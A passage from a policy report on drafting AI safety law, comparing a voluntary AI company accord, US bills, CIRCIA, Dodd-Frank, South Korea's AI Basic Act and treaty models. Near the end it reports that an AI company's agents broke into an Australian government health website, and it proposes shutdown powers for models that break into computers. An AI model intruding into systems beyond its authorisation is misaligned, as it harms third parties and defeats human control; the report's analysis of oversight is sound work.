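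The order of the deadlines is odd, because each company is supposed to have an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due. It will probably negotiate the auditor's contract without knowing what the auditor should measure. One reasonable defence is that auditors with some experience inside the companies could help write better standards. But the standards might then just describe whatever the first contracts covered. A statute could avoid this by requiring each company to revise its contract within, say, 60 days of the standards' publication.

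By early January, observers of the Accord should know whether all six companies have named an auditor. They will need longer to learn what the auditors may see and who receives their findings. A single set of published standards for all six would be a good sign, because private standards for each company would mean that each had in effect written its own.

### The criticism and the administration's case

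The most obvious complaint is that companies face no penalty for ignoring the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International. In a Brookings Institution article, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

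The companies also choose their auditors, and the auditors report to the companies. Financial auditing works partly like this, since a listed company pays the firm that examines its accounts. But after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made those auditors answer to an independent committee of the board and created a public body to inspect their work. The Accord provides for such a committee but not for public inspectors. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency. This would change only a few words of the text, but someone outside the company would then learn of any problems the auditors found.

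The administration argued that companies should be responsible for their own technology. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump presenting the Accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. He compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who had pushed harder than most for a slower pace, signed but called the Accord only "a start". Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the meeting let the government appear to listen to public concern while keeping its view that regulation holds back innovation.

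Sacks also argued, more substantially, that existing laws already punish companies for neglecting safety. If so, a new penalty would add little, and the most useful thing the government could do is get companies to find problems early. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage has happened. The summer's incidents also suggest that, if Mills is right about the hacking law, a company might escape criminal charges even after real damage. It could still face civil lawsuits and action by state officials, and California's attorney general opened an inquiry.

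In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, criticised a Senate proposal to limit major technology firms' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. Anyone who relies on existing law to support a voluntary pledge has good reason to oppose such a proposal, because it would weaken that law.

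The signatures may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and investors can sue a listed company over misleading statements. A promise to hire an outside auditor by December 31 is specific enough for such a case, but a promise of "robust" controls probably is not. This is another reason for drafters to name specific actions and dates, even in a nonbinding text.

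### Length, legal force and the power to block

The United States adopted only one of the eight proposals, the Accord, which was also the shortest. Its length may not be the reason, because unlike the bills it had no legal force, had the president's support and did not need a vote in Congress. With only one success among eight proposals, nobody can separate these explanations statistically, but a few comparisons help.

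Kennedy's bill is the closest match in simplicity. It had one main requirement and even left the companies in control, but it failed. Simplicity is therefore not enough to pass a binding bill that one senator can block.

Voluntary agreements don't seem to need to be short either. In July 2023, seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments from the Biden White House, covering matters such as security testing before release and labels for AI-generated content. The document was considerably longer than the Accord.

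On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order left the legal definition unchanged. Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law. The order bound agencies at once because it needed only his signature, while the statute has to pass both chambers. The two measures have the same subject and sponsor and differ mainly in how many people have to agree. The subject is fairly trivial, though, and an order that cost agencies or companies serious money would have met more resistance.

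The president's support doesn't fully explain which proposals were adopted. Congress still had not enacted his own National Policy Framework for AI (White House, 2026) when the AGORA database of AI policy documents copied it on July 1. That was before most of the incidents, so the comparison is weaker, but it suggests that a White House proposal can also wait a long time when it needs Congress.

In September, California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International. The alarm that led to this binding law produced only a pledge in Washington. One party holds large majorities in both chambers of California's legislature, so it can pass a bill without the other party and doesn't need a text that nobody will object to.

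Together, these cases fit the blocking explanation better than the length explanation. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement a change requires, but counting veto players isn't quite enough. The Accord needed seven signatures, yet if Meta had refused, the other five companies could still have signed and the Accord would have gone ahead. When Paul refused, the bill stopped for everybody. It is more useful for a drafter to ask how many people can stop the text for all the others.

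The Accord's 308 words are even harder to interpret because length is also connected to legal force. A pledge can be short because no court will ever have to apply it. If Congress made the four layers binding, it would have to define a frontier model, explain what makes an auditor independent, name an agency, set a penalty and allow for appeals. These provisions would lengthen the text, and the penalty would give companies a reason to lobby against it. A binding version might therefore fail more because of what the added provisions do than because they take longer to read.

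This weakens the claim that layering keeps the advantage of short texts, but does not refute it. The 2008 Treasury proposal grew to ordinary length and still passed within two weeks. In 2026 one simple bill reached the Senate floor in a day and went no further. Both cases suggest that brevity helps a proposal get considered quickly but does much less to win agreement. Good evidence that length affects the decision itself would be a comparison of two bills of similar strength, one short and one long, that both got an ordinary vote. The Senate held no ordinary vote on any of these bills that autumn.

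### What a drafter could do about it

An advocate with a short binding text should plan its route through the legislature as carefully as its wording. Unanimous consent takes minutes, which is appealing in a crisis, but it suits measures that nobody opposes. Asking for it can still reveal who objects and why. Kennedy learned of Paul's objection and the reasons for it within a day, which is useful if the aim is to win 60 votes later.

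Sponsors can also attach the text to a large bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill or a spending bill. The cyber incident reporting law of 2022, discussed in the first section, passed as part of a huge spending package. A senator who dislikes one provision must then decide whether to hold up the whole package. A short, self-contained module fits into such a bill more easily than a long one, so this may be where brevity helps a proposal most. But few members will read the module, so mistakes are more likely to survive.

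It also makes sense to prepare a pledge and a statute with the same definitions and deadlines. The pledge needs only the companies and an official to receive it, so it can take effect while the statute waits for votes. If the two are prepared separately, the pledge can weaken the case for the statute. Sacks treated the Accord as an achievement in itself, and a legislator who would rather not vote on AI could easily agree that the problem is now under control. That would be harder if the pledge included an end date or a promise to support a named bill. The Accord has neither, only a line about codifying the steps some day.

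### Congress after the midterm elections

The approaching midterms seem to have helped close a policy window, although elections usually open such windows. By mid-September, Everett and Gold thought Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before November 3. Democrats then swept the midterms, and the lame-duck session that Cruz had mentioned began. None of the bills in the table appears to have become law by December 5. Any still unpassed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

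The new Congress may have different priorities, but President Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, can still veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A binding AI bill of any length therefore needs either his agreement or many Republican votes.

The timing gives Congress an opportunity to legislate. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls three days before the new Congress begins, and the minimum standards are due four weeks after that. If the companies meet both dates, a sponsor could write a fairly short bill that makes the published standards compulsory and sends the audit reports to an agency. If some of them miss the dates, the sponsor will have an example of a voluntary promise that failed, which critics of the Accord lacked in September.

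## Leaving technical detail to an agency

A bill that made the Accord's audit standards compulsory could stay short only if someone else wrote the standards. Legislatures usually give that job to a regulator through a framework law. Governments regulate medicines, aircraft and banks this way, and it mostly works, but it can be very slow. The American cyber incident reporting law of 2022 still places no reporting duty on private companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government has suspended most of its fines.

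### How a power becomes a rule

The core in the second section made AI developers report certain incidents to the Secretary of Commerce and let the Secretary change the definitions by rule. A fuller version of that power might read (with invented numbers):

> The Secretary may by rule define the incidents that a company must report and set the form of a report. The definition must include any incident that causes a death. The Secretary must weigh the harm that reports could help prevent against the cost of making them. The Secretary may not apply this Act to a company that has spent less than $10 million training an AI model. The Secretary must publish a proposed rule within 120 days after this Act passes and a final rule within 300 days after it passes.

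The first sentence grants the power and the next three limit it. The line about deaths stops a later Secretary from removing the duty by redefining it, and the $10 million line reassures small companies and the legislators who represent them. The instruction to weigh harm against cost is partly meant for judges, because the US Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That test has been easy to pass. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied it and upheld a telephone subsidy fund by six votes to three.

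The agency then follows the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, takes written comments for a month or two, and answers the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. The White House budget office reviews important rules before the proposal and again before the final version. Each review can take up to 90 days, and officials can extend it. A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Congress can cancel it, though the president can veto the cancellation. Companies and others harmed by the rule can sue, and a court will set aside a rule that exceeds the agency's power, skips a required step or lacks a reasoned explanation.

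The 300 days in the example are therefore very tight. If both reviews took their full 90 days and the public had 60 days to comment, officials would have about 30 days to write the proposal and 30 more to answer the comments. The statute could allow the first version to be an interim final rule, which would take effect at once, with officials collecting comments afterwards. That rule would get less scrutiny, but companies would know their duties within months.

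### What has to stay in the statute

A drafter can test each provision by supposing that the agency will choose the option the bill's supporters like least. If some of them would have voted against the bill knowing that, the choice belongs in the statute. By this test, the statute should generally specify who is bound, what they must do, the penalty, the enforcer and the start date. Reporting forms, file formats and test methods can be left to the agency, because few votes depend on them and engineers will want to change them often.

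Definitions are harder to assign to the core or the agency, because they seem technical but affect companies' obligations. The definition of "serious incident" determines whether a company files two reports a year or two hundred, and a compute threshold determines whom the rules cover. The core therefore carries provisional definitions, and the sample power above limits how far the agency may change them.

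The core also has to work if the agency never supplies anything, and the 2022 cyber law fails that check.

### The cyber incident reporting law of 2022

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, has almost the same core duty as the AI example. Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018, with sitting legislators among its members. In March 2020 the commission recommended a national law on reporting cyber incidents, and it later published draft bill text. That December the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software. Around 18,000 customers had installed the update, including several federal departments. FireEye had come forward voluntarily, and officials wondered how many other companies would have kept quiet.

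SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to SolarWinds, the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack and fears of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. President Biden signed it on March 15, 2022, 15 months after FireEye's disclosure. The commission's work succeeded as preparation. Sherman estimates that roughly 80 percent of its recommendations were in place within five years.

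Congress set the reporting deadlines itself. An organisation has 72 hours to report a serious incident after it reasonably believes that one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. Congress also set the enforcement steps, which start with a request for information and can go on to a subpoena and a lawsuit. But it left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define two central terms, namely which organisations must report and which incidents they must report. The statute limited CISA's discretion by confining the duty to critical infrastructure sectors, listing factors to consider and naming some types of incident that the rule had to include. Congress's damaging choice was to have the duty begin only on the date set in CISA's final rule.

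CISA had two years to propose a rule and then 18 months from publication to finish it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). It published the proposal in April 2024, about three weeks late, which pushed the final deadline back to October 2025. CISA missed that deadline too. Two months before it, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) had reported a new target of May 2026.

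CISA planned public meetings on the rule for March and April 2026 but had to postpone them when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It held them in June. By July, CISA expected to finalize the rule by September, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

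CIRCIA's draft final rule took about four and a half years to reach the White House. At that pace, the draft final rule for an AI bill passed in January 2027 would get there in the summer of 2031. AI can change a lot in that time; ChatGPT did not exist when Biden signed CIRCIA.

Much of the delay came from the question of who should report. CISA proposed to cover nearly every organisation in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors above the official small-business size, plus smaller ones that met criteria for their sector. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) gives the estimated total as 316,244. Industry reacted badly, and officials later indicated that they would adjust the process, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. In June 2026, Khan observed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute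 for Security and Technology, that the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Leaving CISA to decide which companies must report probably helped the bill pass, which supports the claim that layering keeps the advantage of short texts. But it only moved the argument to the agency. If Congress had named a provisional group, such as the operators of the largest pipelines, power grids and hospital chains, some reports could have started in 2022. The coverage would have been crude, and some companies would have had fair complaints, but the government would have had four years of reports to help it write a better rule.

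### Dodd-Frank's several hundred rules

CIRCIA could just be an unlucky case, so a larger sample is useful. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, provides one. It ran to more than 800 pages and still left a great deal to regulators, so writing a long law does not remove the need to delegate.

The law firm Davis Polk, which tracked the Act for years, counted roughly 390 required rules. By mid-2013, about 280 of the deadlines had passed, and regulators had no final rule for around six in ten of them. The share that missed their deadlines was higher, because some of the finished rules were also late. By mid-2016, six years after the Act passed, regulators had finished about 70 percent of all the required rules and had not yet proposed about a fifth.

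Some of the gaps lasted much longer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not finish its rule on comparing executives' pay with company performance until 2022. Six agencies had to agree on a rule about bonuses at financial firms by April 2011. They proposed one that year and again in 2016, and four of them did so again in 2024. The SEC also had to write a rule on oil and mining companies' payments to governments. A judge threw out the first version, Congress cancelled the second, and the SEC adopted a third in December 2020.

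Regulators were working on hundreds of rules at once, so an AI law that needs two or three should do better. The bonus rule also suggests giving each rule to a single agency. Even so, a drafter should assume that the agency will miss its deadline. (What a statute can make happen automatically on the missed date is a separate design problem, which a later section covers.)

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

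South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, without a crisis to prompt it, to take effect on January 22, 2026. The statute contains the main duties. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, label some AI-generated content, and manage the risks of very large systems. Companies that operate high-impact AI also need risk plans and human oversight.

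The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in any of ten areas, including energy supply, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. An eleventh item lets the government add areas by presidential decree (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET translation, 2025).

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves some technical details to an enforcement decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the compute threshold for the safety duty at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in California's law and ten times the European Union's. It also lists factors for judging whether a system is high-impact. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and may extend the deadline once by another 30.

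The safety duty applies only to systems that meet the compute threshold, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad and serious risk to people's basic rights, Digital Today reports. A company above the threshold could therefore argue that it is exempt. The threshold is also easy to misstate. The English translation of the ministry's release describes it in one place as operations per second, although it is the total number of operations used in training. No existing computer comes close to 10²⁶ operations per second, so a statute with that error would not apply to any company.

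Ministerial notices rank below the decree, and non-binding guidelines rank below the notices. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the drafts of September 2025. A notice on safety gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, and the accompanying guidelines explained several ways to measure training compute. This division is sensible because engineers may want to change a measurement method every year and nobody's vote depends on which method is used.

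The ministry had planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but did so on September 8, according to *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a Stimson Center paper. The formal comment period closed on December 22. Two days later the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, as *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported. The president signed it on January 21, 2026, just in time for the Act to take effect the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). Companies had seen drafts for four months, but in a December survey that Lee cites, 98 percent of 101 AI startups did not feel ready.

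The ministry had refused to suspend the duties. Instead, for at least a year, it will generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life, according to International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* reports that ministry documents describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Officials may extend the period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The fines are small anyway, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,000). Lee would replace the grace period with a phased timetable and larger penalties.

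| | US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA) | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | March 2022 | Passed December 2024, promulgated January 2025 |
| Who must comply | Statute names the sectors, CISA chooses the organisations | Statute names ten areas, the decree adds the compute threshold |
| When the duty starts | On the date in CISA's final rule | January 22, 2026, fixed in the statute |
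| Main rule | At the White House on November 10, 2026 | Signed January 21, 2026 |
| Enforcement against companies | None yet | Mostly suspended until at least January 2027 |

The fixed start date seems to explain much of the difference in speed. In South Korea, an unfinished decree would have left companies with duties that nobody had explained, and the ministry would have been held responsible. In the United States, each delay by CISA also postponed companies' duty, so they had no reason to press it to finish. But the fixed date could not make the Korean ministry enforce the law. A legislature willing to allow a grace period should write it into the statute with an end date, so that extending it takes a vote.

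The Korean decree also changed what the law does. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the ministry used rulemaking to alter the Act's logic without amending it. As Park reads it, the statute set out to protect the people whom an AI system affects, and the ministry's rules mainly protect its "users", including businesses that deploy it. When an employer screens job applicants with AI, for example, the employer is the user and the applicants are only affected. Park thinks this narrowed the law at the price of making developers protect sophisticated businesses that often control the system themselves. A presidential council has since called for amendments to the Act. (The ministry funded part of Park's research, which makes the criticism more credible if anything.)

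Layering is supposed to keep crude rules from becoming permanent, and the ministry did adjust the law quickly. But it did so before anyone had experience of the original version, and the change lightened the law's burden. The definition of high-impact AI continued to cause trouble. Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation and gave that definition as the leading example. In July, six months after the law took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that industry was still raising the problem.

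### Courts that expect Congress to be explicit

Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, American judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

If a core applies to "large" AI models without defining "large", a judge will therefore ultimately decide what the word means. Under *Loper Bright*, however, Congress can still give an agency discretion to define a term. The judge then checks whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Congress can give this discretion with a short phrase such as "as the Secretary defines by rule", and CIRCIA has similar wording for both of its central definitions.

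The major questions doctrine is harder to draft around. When an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress. In 2021 it blocked a pandemic ban on evictions that health officials had based on a 1944 disease-control statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it applied the doctrine by name to a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. An official who shut down a leading AI model under a general power to "protect public safety" would probably lose in court for the same reason.

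*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed eleven existing statutes and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI. When President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report safety tests, critics objected that the law is about production, not restriction. The memorandum found the objection weak, but a new statute could have prevented the argument.

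A drafter should therefore name each drastic power in plain words, such as "The Secretary may order a company to stop running an AI model for up to 30 days if the model has broken into another organisation's computers." Each power takes a sentence, so a page has room for perhaps two or three powers. Naming each power also conflicts with the advice of Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, who wanted broad emergency powers because every crisis is different. No wording fully solves this, because Congress can't clearly authorise a response that nobody has thought of, and judges are likely to read a catch-all clause narrowly.

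### The complaint about skeleton bills

In Britain the objection comes from Parliament more than from the courts. Ministers fill in the detail of statutes through regulations, which Parliament can accept or reject but almost never amend. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. In November 2021, two House of Lords committees published reports, *Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat*, attacking the growing use of skeleton bills, which leave nearly all their substance to regulations. The committees complained that ministers were asking for powers before deciding on a policy, and that Parliament had no real chance to examine the policy afterwards.

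This criticism can stop a bill from passing. After strong objections in the Lords to the powers in the Schools Bill of 2022, the government withdrew the first 18 clauses and later dropped the whole bill.

A one-page AI law would invite the same complaint. The best response is to point to the core's provisional definitions, which give legislators something definite to vote on. The sponsor can also publish draft regulations with the bill, though in a crisis these would have to be written beforehand. The statute can also require both chambers to vote on any rule that widens the duty or raises a penalty before it takes effect.

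None of this gives legislators the power to amend the regulations, so they would still have to choose between the minister's version and nothing. A bill could allow amendments, but the regulations would then take about as long as ordinary legislation, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating. The Lords committees are right that Parliament gives something up here, and whether the speed is worth it depends on how bad the crisis is.

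### Companies that help to write their own rules

Agencies have to consult on their rules, and the companies they regulate comment the most. In a study of 40 American rules, Yackee and Yackee (2006) found that business interests sent more than half of the comments and that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted. The study covered fairly routine rules, so its findings may not apply to a rule that gets daily news coverage.

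The later stages of CIRCIA's rulemaking show how access to an agency's decisions works. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the rule's scope and reduce its burden. When the final rule went to the White House, Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) told companies that they could still request meetings with officials there and should move quickly. The text was not yet public. A company that had followed the rule for years could guess what to ask for, but most citizens could not. In Korea, the American technology trade group CCIA (2025) likewise asked the ministry to change the draft decree's transparency duties and its treatment of high-impact AI.

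Industry's objections to a rule are sometimes right, and agencies often learn from companies' comments about problems such as overlapping reporting requirements. The Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements already in force in 2023, and a hospital that has just lost the use of its computers in a cyberattack shouldn't have to fill in several forms about it.

Statutory minimums are probably the best protection, because an agency can't drop an incident that the Act lists, however heavy the lobbying. A statute can also require officials to publish a record of every meeting and every document that a company gives them, including during the White House review. It could also pay for a public advocate with enough staff to answer technical comments.

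These measures work less well where only the companies understand the subject. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with the developers it evaluates to create ways of measuring dangerous capabilities. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party". Public consultation and published reasons would help, but there are no independent experts to consult on a model that only its developer has studied.

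### Agencies without technical staff

An agency also needs people who can write the rule. In September 2026, as CISA was finishing the CIRCIA rule, it was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). AI regulation is harder to staff, because the regulated companies pay far more than a government can.

The statute's drafters could address some of these problems. Section 703 of the Defense Production Act, which the Institute for Law & AI describes, lets agency heads hire outside the normal civil service and pay more, and an AI statute could copy it. Fees from covered companies could cover part of the agency's costs, as drug makers' fees have done for the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Fees that an agency can spend without a yearly vote in Congress would also have protected CISA's public meetings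 from the funding lapse. However, the agency would then depend on the industry for part of its budget.

The agency can also borrow existing standards. To keep a law flexible, Park recommends adopting international industry standards rather than leaving legal duties vague. This works where standards exist, but many of the most serious AI risks have none. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint relies on evaluation methods and qualified assessors that do not yet exist.

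Khan's more practical warning is that the blueprint would override state AI laws, including California's, possibly years before anything replaced them. Congress could override them in one sentence on the day it passes the Act, but CAISI might need years to build the federal system. A drafter can avoid this gap by having state laws lapse only once the federal rule is in force.

Drafting helps least with staffing. A statute can authorise salaries, but a later Congress can refuse the money and a later president can leave the posts empty. If the drafter doubts that the agency will ever have the staff, the core should set requirements that a small office can check, such as a 72-hour deadline for reports, and leave judgments about a model's safety to a module that takes effect when the agency is ready.

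## Splitting a treaty into a short agreement and later annexes

Many governments that leave detail out of a treaty use a framework convention, a treaty that contains general duties and sets up regular meetings of its members. Specific duties go into protocols, which are further treaties attached to the convention. Lists, figures and technical methods go into annexes. Governments usually have to agree on the missing detail with each other later, and any of them can refuse, whereas a legislature that leaves detail to an agency can give it orders and a deadline.

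This division is useful because the parts can change at different speeds. A signature usually shows only that a government intends to join. The treaty binds a state once that state ratifies it, which for a formal treaty in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. It enters into force when enough states have ratified. Corrections would take years if each one had to repeat this process, so some treaties provide quicker procedures.

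| Procedure | Whom a change binds | Example | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Only the states that ratify it | Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, October 2016 | 26 months (six years for the United States) |
| Opt-out | Every party that does not object by a deadline | Amendments to the International Health Regulations, June 2024 | Over 15 months |
| Adjustment | Every party, with no right to object | Faster cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, June 1990 | 8 months |

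If amending an annex requires ratification, the annex is no easier to change than the treaty itself, so the drafter has to specify how annexes are amended as well as how the text is divided between them and the main agreement.

### The ozone treaties

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on March 22, 1985. They promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but did not agree to cut any chemical. They had tried to add a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States and its allies wanted to restrict uses such as aerosol sprays, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. Negotiators could not settle this, so they passed a resolution to keep talking and aim for a protocol by 1987. Two months later, British scientists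 reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol followed on September 16, 1987. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of those levels from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. It also froze three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. The negotiators chose these numbers before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Stronger evidence arrived within months, and the cuts turned out to be much too small.

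The protocol's adjustment rule lets governments correct its figures. A party proposes new figures at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the result binds everyone, including those who voted against it. A government that can't accept the change has to leave the treaty. The 1987 rule also required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so countries that hardly used the chemicals could not outvote the main users. A later amendment replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and all the others. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made holdouts more willing to compromise.

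In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they moved the date for developed countries to 1996.

The London meeting also shows that the choice of procedure affects when new controls take effect and which states they bind. An adjustment can only change the controls on chemicals that the protocol already covers, so the parties needed an amendment to add others, such as carbon tetrachloride. The adjustment took effect for every party in March 1991. The amendment took effect in August 1992, at first only for the states that had ratified it.

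The ozone treaties are good evidence that layering keeps crude rules from becoming permanent, since the parties took less than three years to replace a rule that was too weak. But CFCs were unusually easy to regulate because few companies made them, governments could count them by weight, and substitutes were being developed. The treaties also provide little evidence about speed in a crisis, because the Vienna Convention took several years to negotiate.

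National courts may refuse to enforce adjustments. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not enforceable as American law. Congress had already avoided this problem for the phase-out dates by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency, in the Clean Air Act, to speed up its schedule whenever the protocol's does. An AI treaty with an adjustable compute threshold would need a similar provision in each main country's statute.

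The Kigali Amendment, Chatham House's example of a ready-made treaty text, was agreed slowly. It controls hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do little harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Island states and then the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed a phase-down in 2009, and the parties adopted one on October 15, 2016. The drafts saved some work at the end, as Chatham House argues, but they did not produce an agreement for seven years. The main producers came round gradually, without a sudden disaster to prompt them, and the final text had four different timetables to accommodate them. The US Senate approved it only in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27.

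### The nuclear accident conventions of 1986

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after monitors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. On May 21 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping each other afterwards. Government experts drafted both in four weeks that summer, and the IAEA's members adopted them on September 26, five months after the explosion.

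The drafters could build on guidelines that the IAEA had developed in 1983 and 1984 on mutual assistance and on which events countries should report. These guidelines were voluntary, and the Soviet Union's silence in April 1986 had shown that a country could ignore them. But they gave the experts a vocabulary and a list of the problems to solve. The IAEA later printed the guidelines and the working drafts in the same volume as the finished conventions. As in the 2008 bank rescue, officials had worked through the options before the crisis and wrote the binding text during it.

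The notification convention needed only three states to take effect, and a state could bind itself by signature alone if its own law allowed. It entered into force on October 27, 1986, 31 days after adoption, and now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

Governments gained this speed by leaving several matters vague or optional:

| Matter | What the 1986 texts provide |
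|---|---|
| Which accidents count | Releases that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, with no figure |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
| Accidents with nuclear weapons | Notification is optional, though the five nuclear powers promised it voluntarily |
| Help after an accident | A state that receives a request decides whether it can help |
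| Disputes | A state can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice |
| Penalties and inspections | None |

The assistance convention proved useful within a year. After scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine in September 1987, the country obtained foreign medical and technical help through the IAEA. The notification duty has a weaker record. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan informed the IAEA promptly, but other governments complained that the information was slow and incomplete. The agency's director general flew to Tokyo to ask for more.

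In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no government reported an accident. The levels abroad were too low to harm anyone, so a government could have argued that any accident had no "safety significance" for its neighbours. The treaty's drafters left this judgment to the state where the accident happened, which has the most reason to keep quiet.

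The conventions also left reactor safety to a later treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came eight years after Chernobyl. It relies mainly on national reports that other members review, and it sets no detailed technical standards.

The 1986 nuclear accident conventions support the claim that a layered treaty can be agreed as quickly as a short one, at least if the core duties are easy for governments to accept. Telling neighbouring countries about an accident is somewhat embarrassing for a government but doesn't require it to close a reactor. The conventions are less reassuring about lock-in, because the 1986 wording still stands even though Russia proposed stricter duties after Fukushima.

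An AI version would also have to cover incidents that are harder to trace from abroad. Sweden found out about Chernobyl by measuring radioactive fallout, but the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may notice the break-in without learning whose agent it was. When OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website in 2026, Australia depended largely on what the company or the US government chose to disclose. A convention on AI incidents should therefore list some events that always count as incidents, such as unauthorised access to a foreign government's computers, and set a deadline in hours for reporting them.

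### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

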